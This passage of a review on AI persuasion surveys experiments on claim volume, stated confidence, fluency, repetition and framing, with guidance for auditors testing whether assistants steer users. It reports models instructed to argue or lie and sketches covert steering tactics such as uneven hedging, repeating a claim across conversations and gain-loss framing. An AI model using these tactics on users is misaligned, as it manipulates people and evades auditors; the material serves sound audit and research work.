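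When models made more claims, they also made more false ones. Overall, 81 percent of claims were accurate, but instructions to use facts lowered the accuracy of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o from 78 percent to 62 percent. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and that 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

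One of their results is harder to explain by claims alone. The team trained a second model to predict which replies would change minds, then had a chatbot write at least twelve candidate replies at each turn and send the one that scored highest. For open models from Meta's Llama family, this added 2.3 points of persuasion but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points a claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15 percent of the gain. The chosen replies may have made better arguments, or made the same ones more persuasively, and the published analysis doesn't separate the two. This gap matters to anyone auditing an assistant, because selecting replies for their effect on people could favour a persuasive style without anyone asking for it.

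### An AI at human speed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The 6,923 participants had text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did.

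Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. The debaters had averaged 54 words a message and taken about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI had produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

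On balance, none of the AI's lead remained under the limits, which suggests that neither its polish nor its patience gave it a large advantage on its own. The researchers also counted words that signal conviction. The AI used fewer intensifiers than the human persuaders, but also fewer hedges, and adjusting for these differences did not shrink its lead.

But a tie can hide effects that cancel out. Coaching raised the number of claims the debaters made by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 percent, to between four and five. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many and did no better. The debaters may have picked stronger points, or they may have written in a way that people responded to, since participants rated the AI as more human when it was slow and brief. Limiting length and speed also changes several things at once, including how much time the reader has to think of objections.

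### Facts as arguments and facts as cues

The number of facts may itself be a persuasive cue, since most readers can't check 37 claims in 15 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues give this as one of three explanations that their data can't distinguish. The other two are that each claim persuades a little by itself, and that a longer list is more likely to include the one point a particular reader finds convincing.

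Participants did not judge the accuracy of claims very well. In the 2026 experiments, they were hardly more likely to sense that their partner had lied or made things up when more of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). False claims were linked to persuasion about as strongly as true ones. In the 2025 experiments, telling a model to invent information made it slightly less accurate but did not reliably change how persuasive it was.

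AI can also argue people into conspiracy theories. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Costello and others titled *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. The case for a false theory has to rest on false or misleading evidence, so this finding suggests that the evidence in *Just the Facts* did not have to be sound to persuade people.

Someone who believes an invented statistic and draws the conclusion it supports has reasoned well from a bad premise, so false claims aren't pure cues. Still, the statement that persuasion comes from arguments is weaker than it sounds. Readers are persuaded by content they accept as evidence, and whether they accept it may depend partly on how the assistant presents it.

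How long the effects lasted is a weak test of whether the AI's long lists worked mainly as a cue. If they did, two-route theory predicts that the AI's effect would fade faster than the human persuaders'. When the 2026 team contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (14 percent of the original) and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4 (5 percent). The AI's effect faded more slowly, but both remaining effects are too small and uncertain for the comparison to settle much.

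### Does thinking harder add persuasion?

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tried to vary elaboration directly. In two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, on immigration and on teachers' political views in the classroom, GPT-4 argued against the participant's position. Some participants read a single general message, and others read one adapted to their background and beliefs. The rest had a six-turn conversation in which the AI either argued its case or used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that draws out people's own reasons for changing. The researchers expected the conversations to persuade more by making people think more.

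All four versions moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points, and the conversations were not clearly more persuasive than the single general message. This null result is more informative than most of those in *Just the Facts* because the samples were large enough to detect a difference of 2 points.

Other experiments found conversation more persuasive than a single message. In the *Science* study, conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41 and 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message, while in *Just the Facts* a single message had an estimated 79 percent of the full chat's effect. The amount of content may explain why these results differ from those of Argyle and colleagues, who report that the arguments were similar across their four versions. Several turns of chat can hold many more claims than 200 words. If so, conversation persuades mainly by delivering more material. These results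 don't refute two-route theory, since people don't necessarily think more closely when they take part in a conversation.

### What to expect from a test of cues

These studies are good evidence that when an AI sets out to persuade someone, most of its effect comes from what it claims. But nearly all of them tested cues where two-route theory predicts they will be weakest, so they don't show that cues hardly matter. Participants in *Just the Facts* had written out their evidence for a strongly held belief before the AI responded. In the political studies, paid participants gave an opinion and then discussed that one issue for about 9 to 14 minutes. By contrast, someone who asks an assistant which phone to buy while waiting for a bus may have no view to defend and no wish to read 300 words.

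The AI's task was also unusual, because nearly every model had instructions to change someone's mind. A model with that goal and room for long replies will fill them with claims. An assistant that answers an everyday question in two sentences makes far fewer claims, so its tone could account for a larger share of whatever influence it has, though that influence might still be small.

For planning, 2.4 points on a 100-point scale is a reasonable first guess at what an AI's manner can do when people are paying attention, and a cautious investigator would allow for less. The number of people needed in each of two groups, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a given difference, is roughly

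people per group = 15.7 × (SD ÷ difference)²

The published interval for the baseline version of *Just the Facts* implies that individual changes in belief had an SD of about 21 points. The No Facts group had 129 people, but with that much variation, a study would need about 1,200 people per group to detect a difference of 2.4 points and about 6,900 to detect a difference of 1 point.

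## Sounding certain and being seen as an authority

Confident wording is a good first cue to test because a tester can change how sure a reply sounds without changing its claims, and research on human advisers gives some idea of what to expect. But an AI's certainty is harder to judge than a person's because users seldom find out how often the AI is wrong.

### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

Listeners tend to assume that a speaker who sounds sure knows more and is right more often, a rule of thumb psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone tested it in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004) by asking college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers, who had each estimated the chances that several stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that about 70 percent of the stocks given a 70 percent chance of rising did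 rise. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the other adviser, who was overconfident. Confidence made an adviser seem more knowledgeable and, in the third experiment, affected how many correct calls the students thought the adviser had made.

The third experiment suggested that students high in need for cognition prefer the overconfident adviser more strongly than other students do, contrary to what two-route theory predicts.

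In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues asked people to judge two witnesses to a car accident. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, participants at first found the confident witness more credible, but favored the unconfident one after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. In a follow-up, *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don’t)* (2008), MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy only until they can see how well the two match, and then trust whoever is better calibrated.

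### When confident wording informs and when it misleads

Suppose two assistants each make 300 predictions about whether a car will last, 100 in each of three wordings. All the figures are invented.

| Wording | Accuracy readers assume | Assistant A's accuracy | Assistant B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "will certainly last" | 90% | 90% | 65% |
| "will last" | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| "might last" | 45% | 35% | 65% |

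Both assistants are right 65 percent of the time overall. A reader who acts on A's "certainly" predictions and gets a second opinion on its "might" predictions will do well. B's wording is unrelated to its accuracy, so the same reader will trust its "certainly" predictions 25 points too much and its "might" predictions 20 points too little.

Researchers use two measures to describe the difference. Calibration error is the average gap between assumed and actual accuracy, weighted by how often each wording occurs:

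- A: (0 + 5 + 10) ÷ 3 = 5 points
- B: (25 + 10 + 20) ÷ 3 ≈ 18 points

Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction is worded more confidently than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.77 for A and 0.50 for B, which is no better than a coin toss.

Neither measure reveals a lean toward one option. Suppose half of A's "certainly" predictions are about repaired cars and half are about replacements, and that 80 percent of the repair predictions and 100 percent of the replacement predictions are right. The average is still 90 percent, but the wording makes repair look better than it is. An auditor should therefore fill in the table separately for each option.

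### What users think a model knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) applied both measures to language models in experiments with 301 Americans. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. For each answer, the researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to the answer being correct, which users normally don't see. The model then wrote an explanation, which participants read before estimating the chance that the answer was correct.

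| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model's own probability | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error, people reading ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error, people reading matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Discrimination, model's own probability | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Discrimination, people reading ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
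| Discrimination, people reading matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though the models' probabilities distinguished the two fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by trusting the model too much.

The "matched wording" rows come from a second experiment, in which explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's probability. People trusted the answers more when the wording was more certain. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the probability, and both measures improved. This was a simulation, and they chose the cut-offs between the three wordings to work well on the same data, so the improvement looks somewhat larger than it would be in use. For GPT-3.5,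 discrimination averaged 0.65 over all the cut-offs they tried, still better than 0.59. Better-matched wording did not help people answer the exam questions, because they didn't know enough to replace an answer they doubted.

Length also affected trust. People trusted long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) more than short ones (24 to 34 words), and short ones more than a nine-word statement of the answer and the model's certainty. Yet they were no better at spotting wrong answers with the long explanations (0.54) than with the bare statements (0.57). The long explanations gave reasons, but participants apparently couldn't use them to judge the answer and took the length as a good sign.

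The amount of overtrust depends partly on the choice of questions, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o mini got 85 percent of a 5,000-question sample right but only 63 percent of the questions in the experiment, so someone used to its normal accuracy would have looked overconfident. Poor discrimination is harder to explain this way. The models are also old. Their age matters a lot for calibration, which an auditor has to measure for each new model, but probably much less for how people react to "I am not sure".

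Anyone copying the method should check for changes in content. On a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5's short "not sure" version ended with a different option as the correct answer. Some of the loss of trust may therefore be a response to different claims. The nine-word versions avoid this problem because they differ only in stated confidence.

### Hedges, plain statements and emphasis

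Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, changed only the opening words of an AI assistant's answers. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI, and three saw answers from a fictional search assistant that was wrong on half the questions. For two of those three groups, the researchers randomly chose half the answers to begin with an expression of doubt, so the doubt did not indicate whether an answer was correct.

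| | Agreed with the assistant | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No doubt expressed | 81% | 64% |
| Some answers with "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" or similar | 75% | 73% |
| Some answers with "It's not clear, but it seems like" or similar | 78% | 68% |
| No assistant | 58% | 74% |

Only the first-person wording made a statistically clear difference compared with the group that saw no expressions of doubt. But when Kim and colleagues compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group, the impersonal wording had the clearer effect, lowering agreement from 85 to 71 percent, while the first-person wording lowered it from 80 to 73. The experiment is good evidence that expressing doubt reduces agreement by several points, but it doesn't show which wording reduces it more. The gain in accuracy is also partly due to the design, because the assistant was wrong half the time, so following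 it less was bound to help.

A simulated trivia task gives a finer scale. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues recorded how often people relied on an answer, depending on the phrase that introduced it:

- "I'm not sure, maybe it's": 4 percent
- "I'm pretty sure it's": 52 percent
- "I would answer it's": 68 percent
- "I'm sure it's": 88 percent
- "I am certain it's": 96 percent

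"Pretty sure" did worse than a phrase with no word for certainty in it, so a tester can't rely on intuition to rank phrases.

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, found that sounding more certain does not always make an AI more persuasive. They asked 304 American adults to rate factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100, read an AI reply and rate them again. A language model wrote each reply in a neutral tone, then rewrote it with hedges or with phrases such as "undoubtedly". Hedged replies moved people 10.6 points towards the AI's position, neutral ones 15.6 and emphatic ones 13.2. Neutral replies also made people switch sides more often than hedged ones did, but emphatic replies had no such advantage over hedged ones.

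The two results are compatible. In the trivia task, people had almost nothing but the phrase to judge by, whereas every reply in the newer study contained at least one fact and one source. When a reply already includes some evidence, "undoubtedly" may add nothing, or may sound like a sales pitch. The published tests compare the neutral and emphatic replies with the hedged ones but not with each other, so the evidence that emphasis backfires is weaker than the evidence that hedging lowers persuasion. The replies to factual claims were also always correct, so the result may not hold for incorrect replies.

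Wu and colleagues noticed that the model hedged only when they asked it to, so its default was the neutral tone that persuaded people most. An assistant could steer users by stating the case for one option plainly and hedging the case for the other, without sounding overconfident in any reply. An auditor who only searches for words like "definitely" would miss this.

### Arguing less with an AI

Users also respond to who they think is speaking. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments, carried out with S. Jung, in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against the participant's view. People who thought they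 were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many said that its position was fixed or that it couldn't really hold an opinion. They saw little point in arguing, so they raised fewer objections. This seems different from ordinary deference to an expert. If it explains the effect of the AI label, the label should help weak arguments more than strong ones, because weak arguments invite more objections. A tester could check this by varying the label and the quality of the arguments independently.

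### Trusting an assistant that is always wrong

Tenney's witnesses lost credibility because people learned of their mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people do and don't learn of an AI's mistakes. Students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and said how sure they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI that was told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. In the first four conversations, the AI was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student's original answer. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

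| Share persuaded in the fifth conversation | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: students learned the answers | 95% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: students did not | 90% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: students learned the answers | 67% | 21% |
| Experiment 3: students did not | 38% | 48% |

In Experiments 1 and 2, students were unsure about the last question, and about 40 percent would have switched answers by chance. Experiment 3 was a harder test because the AI had to talk students out of a correct answer they held with 95 percent confidence on average. The difference between 38 and 48 percent could easily be chance, so it isn't evidence that people prefer a bad adviser. But in both experiments without feedback, four wrong answers in a row didn't measurably reduce the AI's influence. With feedback, trust mostly began high and fell after errors.

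Students became somewhat suspicious even without feedback. In Experiment 2, they rated how often the AI had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7, giving the always-wrong version 4.0 and the always-right version 3.0. But they followed both versions equally often.

Experiment 3 also came close to separating the effect of authority from the effect of argument. Some students had no conversation and saw only a message from "The LLM Assistant" that said one answer was correct but gave no reasons. Without feedback, 16 to 19 percent of them switched to the wrong answer, compared with 38 to 48 percent after a conversation and about 3 percent expected by chance. An assertion from an AI was enough to change a fair number of confident, correct answers. The comparison isn't perfect, because the instructions called the conversation partner "an advisor" but described the source of the message as an experimental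 AI assistant.

In a fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared the AI with human persuaders, without telling participants which they had. The AI won agreement 83 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the humans. About half of the participants with a human partner thought they were talking to an AI, and they were no easier to persuade than the rest. This fits poorly with Tomaino's result, though these participants formed their impressions during the conversation, whereas Tomaino's had a label from the start.

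These persuasion rates are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate for everyday use, because the AI was trying to persuade people, the questions were tricky, and few real assistants are wrong every time. The feedback result matters more for an auditor, because people often ask an assistant about things they can't check, or can check only months later.

### Varying certainty in a test

A tester who wants to vary certainty can choose from at least seven kinds of wording.

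| Wording | Example | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "The repair might last two years." | Little |
| First-person doubt | "I'm not sure, but I think the repair will last two years." | Draws attention to the AI as a speaker |
| Impersonal doubt | "It's not clear, but it seems the repair will last two years." | Suggests that nobody knows |
| Numerical probability | "There is a 60 percent chance that the repair will last two years." | Adds a claim |
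| Plain statement | "The repair will last two years." | Nothing (baseline) |
| Emphasis | "The repair will certainly last two years." | Little |
| Appeal to authority | "According to the manufacturer, the repair will last two years." | Adds a source |

Numbers and named sources add information, so replies that include them no longer make the same claims as the baseline. Those replies belong in a separate comparison, for example between "60 percent" and "90 percent" for the same repair. In its design guidance, Microsoft suggests "I am 60% confident that…" as one way to discourage overreliance on AI, but warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with a product's actual users.

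Tests should always include a neutral version of the reply. If Wu and colleagues had compared only hedged and emphatic replies, they would have found a difference of 2.6 points and missed the 5-point difference between hedged and neutral ones. If answers vary as much as they did in the conspiracy experiments, a test that shows each version to a separate group would need about 280 people per group to detect a 5-point difference, and about 1,000 to detect a 2.6-point difference.

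A test needs more than one phrase for each level of confidence, since a result might be peculiar to a single phrase. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) uses ten templates for each of 19 ways of expressing a belief, including weak and strong certainty, hearsay and appeals to authority. The paper tests how language models react, so its results don't carry over to people, but a tester could reuse the templates. Having people rate how sure each phrase sounds before the main experiment also helps. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), a model wrote the same answer at several levels of confidence, and people then rated the sentences.

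To test whether uneven certainty steers people, the tester has to vary certainty about both options. One group reads a reply that hedges its claims about replacement but not those about repair, and another reads the same claims with the hedges moved to repair. If the first group favours repair more than the second, uneven certainty can steer people towards an option. The tester can add two more groups, one with hedges on both options and one with none, to find out whether the effect comes from making one option sound more certain or the other less certain.

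## Fluent wording, repetition and storytelling

A claim can seem truer because it is easy to read, or because the reader has seen it before. Psychologists explain both effects by processing fluency, the ease or difficulty people feel when taking in information. Assistants write smoothly about almost everything, so smooth writing rarely gives one option an advantage over another. Repetition is a more plausible way to steer people, since someone who consults the same assistant every day may see the same claim many times.

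### Why easy claims feel true

The ease of taking in a statement is often a fair sign that it is true. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out that a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one. People learn to rely on this ease, but they notice the feeling more readily than its source, so they also rely on it when it comes from something irrelevant, such as the colour of the text.

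In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B". Some were in blue or red, which stood out on a white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. The students judged the clearly visible statements true more often, but the difference was only about 0.13 SD.

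People learn to associate ease of processing with truth, and they can also learn the opposite. *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2007 study in which the psychologist Christian Unkelbach taught participants that clearly visible statements tended to be false. The participants later judged repeated statements less likely to be true than new ones.

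Vogel and colleagues separated the ease of seeing a statement from the ease of understanding it. Their participants read 28 trivia statements and then judged 56, half of which restated the earlier ones in different words. Half of the 56 appeared in strong contrast to the background and half in weak contrast. On a scale from 1 to 6, having already read the content in other words raised truth ratings by 0.43 points, while strong contrast raised them by 0.10. In a second experiment, the increases were 0.82 and 0.24. The effect of paraphrases is relevant to assistants because they rarely repeat themselves word for word.

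According to a rival theory, repetition works by strengthening the links between ideas in memory. Its supporters found that after reading "Othello was the last opera of Verdi", people processed "Falstaff was the last opera of Verdi" faster but believed it less. Vogel and colleagues think a broader notion of fluency can accommodate this result. Under either theory, an assistant that keeps mentioning a topic won't make a claim about it more believable unless it repeats the claim itself.

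### How much repetition adds

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first reported the repetition effect in 1977. In three sessions, they asked people to rate how likely plausible statements were to be true, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals" (true) and "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials" (false). In the later sessions, participants had already seen half the statements. They rated those statements as more likely to be true each time, and the increase was as large for false statements as for true ones.

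Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After they corrected for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, repetition raised perceived truth by 0.37 SD, with an interval from 0.30 to 0.44. An earlier meta-analysis had put the difference between repeated and new statements at 0.53. The effect depends on the circumstances:

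- It averaged 0.41 SD for ordinary statements but 0.17 for news headlines.
- It fell to 0.10 SD when people judged whether the statements were true at first sight, compared with 0.42 when they did an unrelated task.
- It reversed when people had some sign that a statement was false, such as feedback or an unreliable source. They then believed it slightly less than a new one.
- General warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference.

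The second result is a problem for testers because many persuasion experiments ask participants to rate a claim before the conversation, and that alone could remove most of the repetition effect. It is safer to ask for ratings only afterwards, and to have each person rate both the claims the assistant repeated and similar claims it didn't. Nearly all the evidence comes from comparisons like this, within the same person. Only five of the 366 estimates in the meta-analysis came from comparing separate groups, and their average of 0.17 SD is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

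Repeating a statement makes it seem truer, but each further repetition adds less. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed 57 adults trivia statements up to 27 times and asked them a week later to rate how true each one was on a scale from 1 to 6. New statements averaged 3.64, those seen once before 4.26, nine times 4.78 and 27 times 4.87, so a single earlier exposure produced about half of the total rise.

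Repetition can also backfire. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback in which a newspaper interview made the same claim about microcredit up to seven times. The repetition itself seemed to make the claim more believable, but readers also took it as an attempt to persuade them and trusted the speaker less.

### Fluency effects that failed or shrank

It is now doubtful that making text easier to see makes people believe it more. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not believe them more. Even if the small effects in earlier studies are real, they matter little for an assistant that shows all its text in the same colour.

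There is weaker evidence that concrete wording makes statements seem truer. In a 2010 experiment, 46 people rated statements such as "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson" as truer than versions that used "is by" instead of "wrote". The effect size was 0.48 (the average difference between ratings of the two wordings, divided by the standard deviation of each person's difference). Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019), in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, repeated the experiment with 246 people in person and 220 online. They found effects of 0.08 and 0.11, neither clearly different from zero.

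The best-known failure concerns hard-to-read fonts, which were supposed to make people reason more carefully. In the original experiment, which had 40 participants, scores on misleading maths problems were higher when the font was hard to read. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled that experiment with 16 replication attempts and found no benefit. Across more than 7,000 people, the average scores were 1.43 out of 3 with the easy font and 1.42 with the hard one, according to The Learning Scientists' *The Elusive Effect of Font Disfluency on Problem Solving* (2016). This result is about solving problems, so it doesn't refute the effect of repetition on belief, but it does mean that a tester can't expect a hard-to-read font to make users more critical.

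Relatively few studies have tested rhyme, so its effect is less settled. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999), in *The Keats heuristic*, found that people judged unfamiliar sayings more accurate when they rhymed, as in "Woes unite foes" compared with "Woes unite enemies". In a follow-up, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), warning people to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning reduced this advantage.

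### Polish and repetition in an assistant's replies

Readers find AI text easy to read. When participants in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) compared human and AI texts in pairs, they found the human one more readable only about 30 percent of the time. But ease of reading is a poor guide to an AI's accuracy. In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), readers with no other signals did not reliably distinguish fluent false text from true text.

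This may lead people to trust assistants too much, but equally polished cases for repair and replacement, like equally certain ones, favour neither option. Polish favours repair only if the case for replacement is harder to read. Polish may even have less effect when it is uniform, since people seem to rely most on how easy a statement is to process when some statements are easier than others. Hassan and Barber mixed new and repeated statements for this reason.

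Repetition can work without such a contrast within a reply. Suppose the garage's assistant mentions that "a well-kept engine easily lasts 200,000 miles" when an owner asks about tyres, and again when they ask about fuel and about insurance. Each mention looks harmless, and the owner may have forgotten all three by the time the transmission fails. The trivia studies suggest that the claim will still seem truer to the owner than one they have never seen before.

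We can't tell from these studies how much truer a claim will seem when an assistant repeats it. People in the studies usually had no reason to believe a statement the first time, whereas many users already believe what an assistant tells them, so repetition can increase their belief less. But a user might also treat three mentions from the same source as three confirmations.

### Persuasive and narrative explanations

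Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether a more persuasive style changes decisions. Each of the 320 participants made 20 predictions about either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Each time, they saw a table of facts about the person and GPT-4o's prediction, made their own, and then learned whether they were right. One group of 80 got no explanation of GPT-4o's prediction. Three other groups of 80 each read explanations that GPT-4o had written in one of three styles: neutral, persuasive, or a "propaganda and logical fallacies style".

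Explanations did not make people reliably more or less accurate. People followed the AI more often when it gave an explanation, but the increase over the prediction alone was clear only for neutral explanations. The result for persuasive explanations was borderline, and propaganda seemed to have a smaller effect. In an exploratory analysis, explanations increased agreement with the AI's wrong predictions at least as much as with its right ones, which may explain why accuracy did not reliably change.

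Comparing a prediction with an explanation doesn't measure a cue effect, because the explanation adds reasons. Comparing the three styles comes closer to measuring one, and it showed no sign that persuasive wording increased reliance. But with groups of 80, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 0.44 SD or larger, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

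The styles also changed the arguments. In one example, both of a student's parents had finished high school but gone no further. The persuasive version treated this as an obstacle the student had overcome, while the propaganda version presented it as proof that the family valued education. Average length and reading level were similar across the styles, so matching texts on those two measures does not ensure that they make the same claims.

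A "narrative" here means an explanation in ordinary prose, which need not tell a story. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Martens and others in which people found narratives about a model's predictions more convincing than the technical output alone in at least 90 percent of cases. Yet the narratives did not change how often people's decisions agreed with the model's. In the conspiracy experiment, the version that relied on stories instead of evidence lost most of its effect. Neither study compared a story with a plain statement of the same claims.

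### Changing the presentation and keeping the claims

*Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) varied how AI text appeared on the screen without changing its wording. People found the medium speed, 600 words a minute, the most comfortable to read and rated the text's quality highest at that speed. The experiment measured perceived quality, not belief, but testers should still show every version of a reply at the same speed.

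Other studies let the content vary. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI models passed scientific texts along a chain about a hundred times. Readers found the final versions more credible than the originals, whether the originals were hedged or assertive, but their intended behaviour did not change accordingly. The chain had made hedged language more assertive, so readers may have responded to certainty as well as polish. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people who edited research abstracts felt more confident in their edits when an AI had written the original. Their ratings of the original's readability explained most of the difference, but their confidence may have influenced those ratings.

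Studies of response length have had mixed results. Longer explanations raised trust in the exam-question study by Steyvers and colleagues, but halving the length of the replies in the conspiracy experiment did not make them less persuasive.

Anyone who asks a model to make a reply smoother has to check whether it also changed the meaning. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) cites work by Peters and Chin-Yee showing that AI summaries of research can read clearly while overgeneralising the findings. For example, a smoother reply that drops the qualifier "in some cars" makes a broader claim than the original.

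### Measuring fluency and repetition

Readability scores are cheap but crude. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade a text requires:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

In a 20-word sentence, replacing "gearbox" with "transmission" adds one syllable and raises the score by 0.59 of a grade, although most car owners know both words. Shuffling the 20 words does not change the score. Marusich and colleagues suspected that long variable names from their data had inflated their scores in the same way.

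| Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Readability score | Word order, meaning and how familiar the words are |
| Average sentence length | Short sentences that are hard to understand |
| Reading time | Whether the ease comes from seeing the text or understanding it |
| Readers' ratings of ease | Effects that readers don't experience as ease |
| A language model's rating of fluency | Whether people find the text easy |
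| Repeated claims per conversation | Repetition across conversations |

Asking readers to rate how easy a text feels is the most direct way to measure that feeling, but the ratings can miss an effect of style on readers' judgments. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh's readers found the rhyming and non-rhyming sayings equally easy to understand but still judged the rhyming ones more accurate. For a quick first check, a tester could adapt the instructions in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which tell a model to rate fluency from 1 to 5 and ignore content and accuracy.

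A tester measuring repetition should count claims by meaning, because software that looks for identical sentences will miss paraphrases. The count has to cover all of a user's conversations, with a separate total for each option. Suppose an assistant makes five claims for repair and five for replacement. Over 30 conversations, each repair claim appears in six conversations and each replacement claim in one. The user has seen claims for repair six times as often, but a count within each conversation would find no repetition.

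## Framing, warmth and tone of voice

A tester can make an assistant's reply sound more certain, or make it repeat a claim, without changing its content. Framing, warmth and tone of voice are harder to isolate, because when a model reframes a choice or makes a reply friendlier, it often changes the content too.

### Equivalent frames

Researchers use "framing" to mean two things. Equivalence frames state one fact in two logically interchangeable ways, such as an operation's survival rate and its death rate. Emphasis frames stress some considerations over others, such as the cost of a car repair or its reliability. Only equivalence frames keep the content the same. A change of emphasis usually adds some claims and drops others, so any shift in opinion it causes may come from the arguments.

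In the classic equivalence experiment, reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked two groups of students how to respond to a disease expected to kill 600 Americans. Both groups chose between a programme with a sure result and a gamble, but one group read about lives saved and the other about deaths.

| | Chose the sure option | Chose the gamble |
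|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students): 200 saved for sure, or a one-third chance of saving all 600 | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths (155 students): 400 deaths for sure, or a two-thirds chance that all 600 die | 22% | 78% |

The sure option is the same in both rows, yet support for it differed by 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to how people value gains and losses. The difference between gaining $10 and gaining $20 feels larger than the difference between gaining $110 and gaining $120, and losses work the same way. Saving 200 people therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which favours the sure option. Losing 400 feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, which favours the gamble.

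In each version, both programmes had the same frame, so framing, unlike certainty, can steer users even when an assistant treats both options alike. Describing both options as gains favours the safer one, and describing both as losses favours the riskier one. If repairing the car has a predictable result and buying a used replacement is a gamble, an assistant could favour repair by describing both options in terms of the money the owner keeps. An auditor who checked only that both options had the same frame would find nothing wrong.

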